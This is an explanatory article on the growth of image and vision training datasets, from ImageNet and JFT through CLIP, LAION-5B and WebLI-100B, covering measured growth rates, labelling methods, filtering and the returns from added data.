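# The growth of image and vision training datasets, from ImageNet to LAION and after

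## How the growth of image datasets was measured

A training dataset is the collection of examples a machine-learning model learns from. For a vision model, which classifies, describes or produces pictures, the examples are images, often with a category ("tabby cat") or a line of text attached. For a language model, they are passages of text. A training program feeds the examples to the model in small batches, measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. It often makes several passes through the whole dataset.

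The standard version of ImageNet, a labelled image collection that much of the vision research of the 2010s relied on, holds 1.28 million images. In 2025, researchers at Google described a dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, each an image and the text found beside it on the web. The Google dataset is about 78,000 times as large.

People who forecast AI progress track dataset growth because data is one of the things developers must scale up to get better models. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) treat data as one of three main factors in performance, along with algorithms and compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training). They rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data or its computing power. Under the law they use for language models, a developer with ten times the compute should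 train on roughly three times as much data. If that data does not exist, the extra compute improves the model less. In 2022 Epoch AI, the research group where most of these researchers worked, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. The figure came from a poll of some of the team, so it is only a considered guess, but even such a guess requires an estimate of how fast datasets had been growing.

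### What counts as a data point

Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho had produced that estimate earlier in 2022, in a study for Epoch AI called *Trends in training dataset sizes*. They compiled a database of more than 200 notable models and looked up or worked out how much data each had learned from. A model counted as notable if its paper had over 1,000 citations, it advanced the state of the art, its historical importance was indisputable, or it had been deployed in an important setting. They then sorted the models into domains by task. Vision, with 55 models, covered classifying and generating images, and language, with 79, covered classifying and generating text. Speech, games, recommendation and "drawing" (making images from a written description) had 10 to 13 models each.

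Dataset size has no standard measure, and Villalobos and Ho considered several candidates. Raw file size in bytes overstates images and video because much of their data is redundant. A high-resolution photograph has many times the pixels of a low-resolution one without having many times the content. Compressed file size removes some of that redundancy, but it depends on the compression method. Information theory offers measures that are better in principle. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the data, but no procedure can compute it in general. Entropy and mutual information are more practical, but they are often hard to estimate for real datasets.

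The researchers defined the size of a dataset as the number of unique data points used in training, where a data point is one image for vision and one word for language. They acknowledge that this measure counts a thumbnail 16 pixels wide the same as a 4K photograph. But papers nearly always report the number of images used, so the measure can be collected for both old and new models.

Only unique data points count, so repeated passes over the same data don't increase the total. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* gives the example of someone learning from 100 different bird photos, whose dataset is 100 however often they review them. Epoch AI's companion document, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, also excludes the rotated, shifted or resized copies that researchers often make to add variety to their training images, because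 these take almost no effort to produce. Where images come with captions, Epoch AI counts image-caption pairs. It records one well-known captioning set, which has 82,783 training images with five sentences each, as 413,915 data points. For text, it converts tokens, the word fragments that language models process, to words at a rate of 0.75 English words per token. The document aims for the right order of magnitude, which is about as precise as these conversions allow.

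### The growth rates

To get a growth rate, Villalobos and Ho fitted an exponential trend to each domain. This amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithm of dataset size plotted against publication date:

log₁₀(size) = a + g × year

The slope g is the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) per year. Dataset size multiplies by 10^g each year and doubles every 0.301/g years, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. In the table below, the model counts and OOM figures come from Villalobos and Ho, and the last two columns follow from these formulas.

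| Domain | Models | OOM per year (95% interval) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 55 | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.11) | 23% (20 to 29%) | 40 months (33 to 45) |
| Language | 79 | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.28) | 66% (51 to 91%) | 16 months (13 to 20) |
| Drawing | 10 | 0.43 (0.17 to 0.64) | 169% (48 to 337%) | 8 months (6 to 21) |

In October 2022 Villalobos and colleagues restated the trends as doubling times of 41.5 months for vision (interval 30.4 to 48.3) and 15.8 months for language (interval 11.2 to 20.9). These fit the earlier results. A doubling time of 41.5 months is equivalent to 0.087 orders of magnitude per year, which rounds to 0.09. For language, 15.8 months is equivalent to 0.229, which rounds to 0.23. Villalobos and Ho give 0.23 in their discussion but 0.22 in their table.

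The gap between the domains widens quickly. Over ten years, a dataset growing by 0.09 orders of magnitude per year becomes about 8 times as large, while one growing by 0.22 becomes about 158 times as large.

### Why the two rates are hard to compare

Vision researchers were slower to gather data in the sense that a typical notable vision model of 2020 did not use vastly more images than its predecessors. But the trend line is fitted to all notable models, large and small, and forecasters usually want to know about the largest.

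For vision, the fitted growth rate of 0.09 orders of magnitude (23%) per year describes ordinary practice, not the largest datasets. About a third of the vision models from 1998 to 2016 used either ImageNet or MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each new paper that reuses an old benchmark adds another point at the old size, which flattens the trend line. The largest image set in the study's data up to 2016 was ImageNet, with around a million images, and by 2022 it was Google's internal JFT-3B, with 3 billion. That increase took about six years, but would have taken nearly 39 at the fitted rate. The actual rate was closer to 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, though this is a rough estimate because it uses only two end points.

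Small text datasets fell out of use, which raised the growth rate this method gives for language. Up to 2014, some notable language models were still trained on fewer than 200,000 words. After 2016, virtually all were trained on more than 100 million. Losing the smallest datasets raises the average even if the largest don't grow. Small and medium image datasets stayed in use, so some of the gap between the growth rates of 0.09 for images and 0.22 for language probably reflects how long researchers kept their old benchmarks, not how fast anyone was collecting new data.

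The narrow interval around the vision rate does not protect against this, because it measures the scatter of the points around a single straight line and assumes that such a line is the right description. Villalobos and Ho thought it too early to tell whether the few very large sets after 2016 would change the rate. They also noticed an odd gap, with hardly any models trained on between 1 million and 100 million images, and attributed it to the small sample. By October, Villalobos and colleagues were describing the historical image trend as having "stopped" in the past four years, meaning that new models had appeared with far more data than the trend implied. They still thought future growth of 18% to 31% a year was likely, which is almost exactly the old doubling-time interval converted to percentages.

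Villalobos and Ho put text-to-image models in a separate drawing domain, although these models also learn from images. Some of the largest image collections of the period therefore had no effect on the vision slope. The largest drawing dataset had 4 billion data points, more than any in the vision domain. Drawing datasets had grown at 0.43 OOM per year, but that rate is too uncertain to use because it comes from ten models and its interval runs from 48% to 337% a year.

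Finally, images and words are different units, and Villalobos and Ho warn that dataset sizes are not comparable across domains. A rough calculation shows how much the unit matters. Many recent vision models cut each image into square patches and process the patches much as a language model processes tokens. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into squares 14 pixels on a side, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. At that rate, the largest image set of the time, with 3 billion images, makes about 770 billion patches. Epoch AI's records list 580 billion words for Google's language model PaLM, from April 2022, or about 770 billion tokens at 0.75 words each. GPT-3, from 2020, comes to about 500 billion tokens. The image set looks hundreds of times smaller than the text sets when images are compared with words, but counted in patches it is about as big as the sets behind PaLM and GPT-3. It is still only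 a third the size of the largest text set that Villalobos and Ho found, which had 1.87 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens.

A patch is still not equivalent to a token. A patch of blue sky gives a model very little information, and Villalobos and colleagues point out that images vary in resolution, so the number of pieces per image is much less settled than the number of tokens per word. Counting every image as 256 patches would not change the growth rate, but in practice the number of patches per image has not stayed fixed. An MNIST digit is 28 pixels wide and would make only four patches of that size. A count in patches would therefore show image data growing faster than a count in images does, though nobody in this literature has fitted that trend.

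### Later figures

Epoch AI's newer estimate for language datasets is that they grow by a factor of 3.7 per year (0.57 orders of magnitude), doubling about every six months, with the largest models using tens of trillions of words. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) uses the same database and gives a slightly lower rate, a tripling every year since 2010.

The 3.7 figure and the 2022 study's 1.66 cover different periods, so they don't by themselves show that growth has more than doubled its pace. Villalobos and Ho measured the language trend from 1990, while the models in Epoch AI's current series start in 2010, so the newer trend leaves out two slow decades. Some acceleration is still plausible, and Villalobos and Ho already suspected one after 2014. The units have also changed slightly. Our World in Data now describes the token as the typical unit for language models, which makes a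 dataset look about a third larger than a word count would, though this effect is small next to a yearly factor of 3.7. The language series also includes some models that learn from images and text together, among them CLIP at 400 million data points and ALIGN at 1.6 billion, and for these two the data points are image-text pairs.

No comparable update for vision has turned up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth rates for training compute and chip performance but not for dataset size in any domain. The text of Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page based on Epoch AI's database, gives no rate for vision either. The 2022 estimate of 0.09 OOM per year is therefore still the one to quote, along with its date.

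Anyone can download the database and fit a new line, but it would not be a straightforward extension of the old one. The database now tracks over 3,700 models, and the criteria for notability have changed. A model can qualify by having a million monthly users or by costing more than a million dollars to train. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even a record marked "confident" may be off by a factor of three, which is more than five years of growth at 23% a year. If these errors are random, they tend to cancel out across many models, but any single record is still unreliable.

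Image datasets have become harder to measure because the largest models are mostly no longer built for vision alone. In late 2019, the largest vision model, Google's image classifier Noisy Student, used 2.6 × 10²² operations of compute, similar to the 3.3 × 10²² used by the largest language model, Google's T5. By the spring of 2023, the language model PaLM 2 used 7.3 × 10²⁴, nearly forty times the 1.9 × 10²³ used by the image model ViT-22B. According to Epoch AI, standalone vision models never caught up, and developers instead built image processing into large general models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch AI lists a single dataset size for GPT-4, 4.9 trillion data points, with no separate count of images.

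## ImageNet, JFT and Instagram: why labelled image sets stayed small for so long

For most of the 2010s, the leading vision models were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, though the full collection held eleven times as many. In 2017, researchers at Google published results from training on 300 million images, and in 2018, researchers at Facebook published results from 3.5 billion.

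### How ImageNet was built

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into a hierarchy of concepts, so that "German shepherd" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, who started the project at Princeton, wanted to illustrate each concept with photographs from the internet. In slides from 2017, Li and Deng (*Where have we been?*) calculate how long their first plan, which relied on undergraduates, would have taken. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate images for each, three people checking every image and a speed of two images per second, the job would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working without a break. They also considered using software for part of the work, but reasoned that a dataset made by machines could only match the best algorithms of its time. They eventually used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an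 online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how ImageNet's images were collected and labelled. The team queried several image search engines with the synonyms for each concept. Because a search engine typically returned at most about a thousand images, they added words from parent concepts ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers then looked at batches of candidate images next to a definition of the concept and marked the ones that showed it.

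Because workers make mistakes and disagree, the ImageNet team had several of them judge each image. For each concept, at least ten people voted on an initial sample of images, and the team used those votes to estimate how much agreement a trustworthy label required. It might take five votes to confirm that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm that it showed any kind of cat. The remaining candidate images collected votes until they reached the required confidence. Independent checkers reviewed a sample of categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct.

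The full 2011 release of ImageNet holds 14.2 million images in about 22,000 categories. The standard training set is much smaller because it comes from a yearly competition with 1,000 categories, which the ImageNet team ran from 2010 to 2017. From 2012, the competition's training set had 1,281,167 images. The organisers fixed this subset so that teams would compete on methods rather than data, while the rest of ImageNet continued to grow.

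Better models quickly reduced error on that fixed set, with practically no increase in data. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category is not among a model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error was 28.2% in 2010. It fell to 16.4% in 2012 with AlexNet, the neural network that turned the field towards deep learning, and to 3.57% in 2015 with ResNet, a much deeper network. By 2017 it was 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

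The same million images also became the standard starting point for other tasks. Researchers would pre-train a model on ImageNet and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set for their own task, such as finding pedestrians. In 2017 Li and Deng remarked that most work still used only 1 million of their 15 million images for pre-training.

### JFT-300M and the logarithm

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tried to find out what a model would gain from a few hundred times more images. It used JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset closely related to the data behind the company's image search. An algorithm had labelled the images using signals from web pages, the links between them and user feedback. It started from over a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million labels for 300 million images, in 18,291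 categories. About 20% of the labels were wrong; for example, some tortoise-shell glasses were labelled as tortoises.

Even so, pre-training on JFT-300M helped on every task the researchers tried. A 101-layer ResNet that learned from ImageNet alone classified 77.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly on its first guess, and one pre-trained on JFT-300M reached 79.2%. On COCO, a benchmark for locating objects in photographs, the score went from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. To see how the gain depended on the amount of data, Sun and colleagues also pre-trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images:

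performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in images therefore adds the same b points but is ten times as hard to collect as the last. At the 23% annual growth that Villalobos and Ho fitted for vision datasets, a tenfold increase takes about eleven years.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more images from the effect of more training. Every model made about four passes through its own subset, so the model with 300 million images also received 30 times as much training as the model with 10 million. Some of the improvement shown in the curve may therefore come from the extra training. On the other hand, Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data, because four passes through JFT-300M took two months on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), which left no time to find the best training settings.

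Switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M helped larger models more, raising the COCO score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer ResNet and by 3 points for a 152-layer one. The number of categories mattered much less than model size. When both were trained on 30 million images, a model that learned about 941 categories scored 31.2 on COCO and one that learned all 18,000 or so scored 31.9.

### Billions of images

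A year later, Facebook researchers trained models on more than ten times as many images. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) used up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images, with the users' own hashtags as labels. These labels cost nothing because people had already typed them, but they are weak because nobody has checked that they describe the picture. The researchers chose hashtags that match nouns in WordNet, downloaded images that carried them and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. The full set had about 17,000 distinct hashtags, and training one of the larger models on it took 22 days on 336 GPUs.

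Their best ImageNet accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 79.8% for the same kind of model trained on ImageNet alone. The model that reached 85.4% was the largest they tried, and it was pre-trained on 940 million of the 3.5 billion images, selected with about 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet's categories. In a separate comparison, they froze a smaller model after pre-training and retrained only its final layer. Pre-training this model on all 3.5 billion images instead of the 940 million raised its accuracy from 83.3% to 83.6%. The extra images helped more on harder tests with 5,000 or 9,000 categories, where the wider range of hashtags was useful.

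Up to about a billion images, accuracy again rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor. Between 1 billion and 3.5 billion, it rose by less. This slowing appeared on the standard ImageNet test, where some is inevitable because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but also on harder tests, where the models were far from that limit. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that their models were too small for so much data. The larger models did gain more from each increase in data, which supports this conclusion, but none was large enough to settle the question.

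Wrong labels did less harm than one might expect. When the researchers replaced 10% of the hashtags with random others, accuracy fell by less than one point, and with 25% replaced it fell by about two. Label quality still mattered. In a 2022 follow-up, *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues pre-trained a model on 3.6 billion Instagram images and got 88.6% on ImageNet. The same model design had reached that score after pre-training on JFT-300M, which was one-twelfth the size. The two training set-ups differed, so the comparison is loose, but a good deal of a dataset's value clearly depends on more than the number of images.

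Google's counterpart to the Instagram set was JFT-3B, which has nearly 3 billion images, labelled partly automatically with about 30,000 categories. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) used it to train models of 5 million to 2 billion parameters that process images as patches. The smallest models performed the same however many images they were trained on. A larger model, tested with only ten labelled examples per ImageNet category, could not get below 27% error when pre-trained on 30 million images, but reached 19% with more. The largest models still improved when the pre-training set grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images, and the best reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

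When Zhai and colleagues replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B and kept everything else the same, small and large models both gained about one point. The gain appeared before the models had seen 300 million images. No image had yet been repeated in training, so JFT-3B's larger size could not explain the gain, and the new set must have had better images or better labels. Comparing results on the two JFT sets therefore overstates how much quantity contributed.

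The study also replaced the simple logarithm with a curve that levels off. For the best models at each level of compute C, the error E followed

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

Here a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The floor c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and d accounts for even a trivial model getting some images right.

Villalobos and Ho named JFT-3B as the largest image set in their vision data, but the first Instagram set was half a billion images larger and three years older. With that set included, the largest published training sets of labelled or hashtagged images stayed near a million for years, jumped to 3.5 billion by 2018 and then hardly grew, since the 2022 Instagram set was only 3% larger than the first.

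### Why text grew faster

The reuse of benchmarks explains some of the gap in growth between image and text datasets, but image datasets did stay at about a million images for a long time, and that still needs an explanation.

Labelled image sets stayed small even though images were plentiful. In June 2014 Yahoo released YFCC100M, a public collection of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under Creative Commons licences. It had 77 times as many photos as ImageNet's training set. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015) report in *YFCC100M* that 68.6 million of the photos had user tags. They also mention that Facebook was receiving over 350 million new photos a day, which is an ImageNet training set roughly every five minutes. A set of 80 million web images had existed since 2008, though these were only 32 pixels wide and had many labelling errors.

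Results from YFCC100M were less encouraging. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) trained AlexNet to predict the words in each photo's title, caption and hashtags. Its predictions kept improving well beyond 1 million photos and levelled off only after about 50 million. But pre-training on the whole collection prepared networks for other tasks only about as well as pre-training on ImageNet, despite using 77 times as many photos. On PASCAL VOC, an older object-recognition benchmark, AlexNet scored 62.4 with Flickr pre-training and 59.8 with ImageNet. GoogLeNet, a newer network, scored 73.2 with Flickr and 77.1 with ImageNet.

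Joulin and colleagues suspected that their networks had too little capacity for such varied data. Sun and colleagues agreed that this was the main reason, and added that Flickr photos are less diverse than images from the whole web and have noisier labels. Later gains with bigger models fit the capacity explanation, but those models also learned from different images, so nobody has cleanly separated the effect of model size from that of the training images.

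Small models can explain only part of the pause. AlexNet, a 2012 model, still benefited from training on up to 50 million photos, so capacity was no reason to stop at 1.28 million. Model size also doesn't explain why image datasets lagged behind text datasets, since Epoch AI found that the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute until 2020. Vision researchers could have built larger models and datasets if they had expected them to be worthwhile.

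Labelling better explains the difference from text. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so every word in a document serves as the label for the words before it. Images have no such built-in labels. In *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) repeat an argument that this is hard to overcome because a model can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary, but can't list every possible way to fill in a missing piece of a picture. They worked at Scale AI, which sells data labelling, and had a commercial interest in their conclusion that human labels remained indispensable. But Google's researchers also wrote in 2021 that the most successful pre-training used labels for vision and not for language.

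Some researchers tried to train without labels. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (Ni, Pearce and colleagues, 2015) trained a network with 15 billion parameters to reconstruct all 99.2 million photos, using 98 machines for eight days. Parts of the network came to respond to buildings, aircraft and text. The researchers presented the work as preliminary and gave no benchmark scores, so it offered others little reason to abandon labels. Label-free methods became competitive with labelled training only several years later, around the time web captions began to replace labels.

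The cost of labels does not explain why most researchers ignored the roughly 13 million images that ImageNet's workers had already labelled outside the standard training set. The most likely reason is the shared benchmark. A researcher who trained on the usual 1.28 million images could compare a new design directly with everyone else's, while one who used more could not tell whether an improvement came from the design or the extra data. Researchers also lost little by ignoring the extra images. When Mahajan and colleagues pre-trained on larger parts of ImageNet, 10.5 million images worked no better for COCO than 6.6 million.

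Private ownership then kept the new, larger sets from being widely used. Outsiders could not download JFT or the Instagram images, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody else could replicate their results. This secrecy helps explain why the typical model changed so little after 2017, but not why few people trained on YFCC100M before then, when it was free to use. In 2021 Emam and colleagues found that new open labelled image sets had stayed about the same size since 2012. A year later, Singh and colleagues wrote that ImageNet's 1.28 million images were still by far the most common choice for pre-training.

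## CLIP, LAION and WebLI: images paired with web text

In early 2021, OpenAI and Google each described a model that learned, without labels, from images and the text beside them on the web. By 2025, the largest collection of such image-text pairs held 100 billion.

### Learning from text instead of labels

OpenAI's model, CLIP, consists of two networks that learn together. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its own text get similar vectors. At each step the training program takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. In the direction from image to text, it reduces this error:

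L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ]

Here xᵢ is the vector of image i, yⱼ is the vector of text j, and σ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives to the right text out of the N in the batch. A second term does the same from text to image. Each CLIP batch held 32,768 correct pairs among about 1.07 billion possible pairings. The other texts in the batch serve as the wrong answers, so nobody has to list categories or sort images into them.

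CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with those of the category names and picking the closest. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP matched the original 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training images.

In 2015, Joulin and colleagues trained networks on Flickr photos to predict the individual words that came with each photo. Radford and colleagues made training about four times as efficient by switching from predicting words to matching images with whole texts. They also found that many titles in the Flickr collection were camera file names, and that only about 15 million of its 100 million photos had a title or description in ordinary English.

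OpenAI therefore gathered its own 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It drew up 500,000 search terms, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. Although it didn't rely on labels, the dataset was only about a ninth the size of Facebook's 2018 Instagram set.

Google's model, ALIGN, used more pairs and did less to clean them. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, collected 1.8 billion images with their alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for screen readers or for when an image fails to load. They removed pornographic and very small images, texts that more than ten images shared, and texts that were very short, very long or full of rare strings. Plenty of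 noise remained, such as "thumbnail for version as of 21". (Epoch AI's record has 1.6 billion pairs. That fits the training schedule better, since 1.2 million steps of 16,384 pairs make 12 passes through 1.6 billion.)

ALIGN classified 76.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly without using ImageNet's training images. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports 76.2% for CLIP. ALIGN was trained on more than four times as many image-text pairs as CLIP but did almost no better on this test, though the two models also differed in design. ALIGN was better at finding the right picture for a caption, with 45.6% correct on COCO against CLIP's 37.8%.

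Larger collections followed. Schuhmann and colleagues list 6.6 billion pairs for BASIC, a successor to ALIGN. Google built WebLI, which has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, to train PaLI, but PaLI used only the best-matching 10%, or about 1 billion pairs, according to *Vision Generalist Model* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025). DataComp, a benchmark for comparing data-filtering methods, offers a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, according to *DanQing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026). These figures mix pools of available data with the sets used for training, so they make growth look smoother and faster than it was.

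### Building LAION-5B

Outside researchers could not download the datasets behind CLIP, ALIGN or BASIC. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, set out to build a public equivalent from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages that adds a snapshot of around 3 billion pages roughly every month.

Schuhmann and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A program searched the archive for image links with alt-text and sorted the texts into English, other languages and no clear language.
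2. About 300 small rented servers downloaded the images. Each handled 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, a rate at which 50 billion links take roughly four to six months.
3. The program dropped texts under 5 characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and images that were suspicious, oversized or redundant.
4. CLIP computed a vector for each image and each text. The program discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP for the latter.

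LAION's last filtering step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate image-text pairs, leaving 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion had English text, 2.26 billion had text in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text with no clear language, often product or place names. LAION published the links and texts, and users downloaded the images themselves.

CLIP models trained on 400 million of LAION's pairs performed almost as well as OpenAI's originals, so the public data was about as useful per pair as OpenAI's private data. LAION-5B still depended partly on OpenAI's set, because LAION used a model trained on that set to choose which pairs to keep.

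LAION-5B contains fewer than 5.85 billion distinct images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 700 million, or 12%, are duplicates. Datasets distributed as links also shrink as pages disappear. According to Shen and colleagues, users can still download about 70% of the images in YFCC100M and about 60% of those in several other public datasets.

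*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset at once. It compared the entries with lists from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 suspect links and reissued the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs. LAION also filtered out other sexual content, removing 65 million pairs from one version and 176 million from a stricter one. This filtering accounts for only part of the drop from 5.85 billion pairs.

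### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether far larger datasets were worth having. At Google DeepMind, they collected WebLI-100B, a dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language.

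Every model trained on 100 billion examples, which took 100 passes through the smallest set, ten through the middle one and one through the largest. Because the amount of training was equal, unlike in Google's 2017 experiment with JFT-300M, any difference between the models comes from having new images instead of repeated ones.

The error rates below are for the largest model, which has about 600 million parameters. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from around the world.

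| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: name the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO: find the caption for an image | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Dollar Street: name the object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Google Landmarks: name the landmark | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Dollar Street: say where the photo is from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Increasing the training data from 1 to 10 billion image-text pairs cut the error on ImageNet by 4 points, but increasing it from 10 to 100 billion cut it by only 0.7. Across the standard benchmarks together, the second increase made no statistically detectable difference. A model trained ten times over on 10 billion pairs would do almost as well as one trained once on 100 billion different pairs.

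Dollar Street geolocation improved much more. A medium-sized model went from 35.9% to 41.7% correct when it trained on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute such gains to better coverage of rare subjects. About 35% of the data is in English, so 10 billion pairs already include about 3.5 billion in English. Only 0.036% is in Telugu, an Indian language, so 10 billion pairs include 3.6 million in Telugu and 100 billion include 36 million. Retrieval also improved more in languages that are rare in the data than in widely used ones.

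The big improvement in the table was in guessing where a photo came from, while naming the objects in Dollar Street photos improved by just 1.2 points. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that models need 100 billion pairs to work well across cultures. Changing the mix of languages may also provide some of the benefit with less data. When the researchers raised the share of each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training examples, results in those languages improved and results in the others fell only slightly.

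The team used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with an unfiltered English sample of the same size. Models trained on the filtered set did better on standard benchmarks but worse on tests of cultural diversity. LAION-5B's similarity threshold probably had a comparable effect, since it relied on the same kind of score.

### Keeping about a tenth

Other developers collected billions of images and then trained on a small part of them. The clearest example is Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images alone, without labels or text. During training, the network learns to produce matching representations of several crops of the same image and to predict the content of hidden patches in a compressed form.

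For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion public Instagram images. An earlier model, DINOv2, turned each image into a vector. A clustering program sorted the vectors into 200 million groups of similar images, then merged these in stages into 25,000. Sampling evenly across the groups gave a balanced set of 1.69 billion images, in which popular subjects no longer dominated. The team then added images that resembled those in selected research datasets, and also added some public datasets, including ImageNet.

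In a shortened training run, training on this mixture gave better results than training on the raw pool on all five tests. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.2% on ImageNet, and from 70.1% to 87.0% on iNaturalist, a test of recognising plants and animals. The ImageNet comparison is somewhat unfair because the mixture contains ImageNet's own training images. The balanced set without those additions still scored 81.3% on iNaturalist, but it did slightly worse than the raw pool on one of the two ImageNet tests.

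The experiment gives more evidence about which images to use than about how many. The shortened run lasted 200,000 steps. At DINOv3's usual batch size of 4,096, each model would have processed about 820 million images, which is less than one pass through even the smaller set.

LingBot-Vision, a model from July 2026, used 161 million training images, a tenth as many as DINOv3. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) selected the images from about 2 billion. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, they report that the model matches or beats DINOv3 on dense tasks, which require a prediction for every part of a picture, such as its distance from the camera. DINOv3's largest version has about six times as many parameters.

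Fu and colleagues credit LingBot-Vision's success with fewer images to their training method, which hides the patches that contain the edges of objects and makes the model reconstruct them. They have good evidence for this, because when they trained two models on the same ImageNet images, the new method raised a standard depth score from 81.4% to 84.7%. Siméoni and colleagues had also found that performance on dense tasks, such as estimating depth, got worse late in training even as classification improved, and they had to add a correction. The training method was limiting models on dense tasks, so LingBot-Vision's success does not show that extra images are useless for recognising objects.

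Several projects kept a similar share of what they collected:

| Dataset or model | Pool | Kept for training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | 50 billion | 5.85 billion | 12% |
| WebLI, as used for PaLI | 10 billion | about 1 billion | 10% |
| DINOv2 | 1.2 billion | 142 million | 12% |
| DINOv3, balanced set | 17 billion | 1.69 billion | 10% |
| DanQing (Chinese pairs, 2026) | 1.05 billion | about 100 million | 10% |
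| LingBot-Vision | 2 billion | 161 million | 8% |

The resemblance partly reflects the thresholds developers chose. Still, getting ten times as many training images by these methods requires a pool roughly ten times as large. The number of images kept also leaves out earlier data that influenced the selection, such as the data used to train DINOv2, which helped choose the images for both DINOv3 and LingBot-Vision.

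### Video and multimodal models

Video is harder to count because the number of images depends on how many frames the model uses. The training data for Flamingo, a 2022 model that handles images, video and text, included 27 million video-text pairs, according to Wang, Rao and colleagues, and 312 million image-text pairs. If each video lasted ten seconds and the model used one frame per second, the videos would add 270 million images, nearly as many as the image pairs. At ten frames per second, they would add 2.7 billion.

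As with GPT-4, Epoch AI gives only a single total for newer multimodal models, which process text and images together. It lists 30 trillion data points for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 3 trillion for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, both from 2025, compared with 1.6 billion for PaLI, a multimodal model from 2022. The newer totals are so much larger mostly because the unit changed from image-text pairs to words or tokens.

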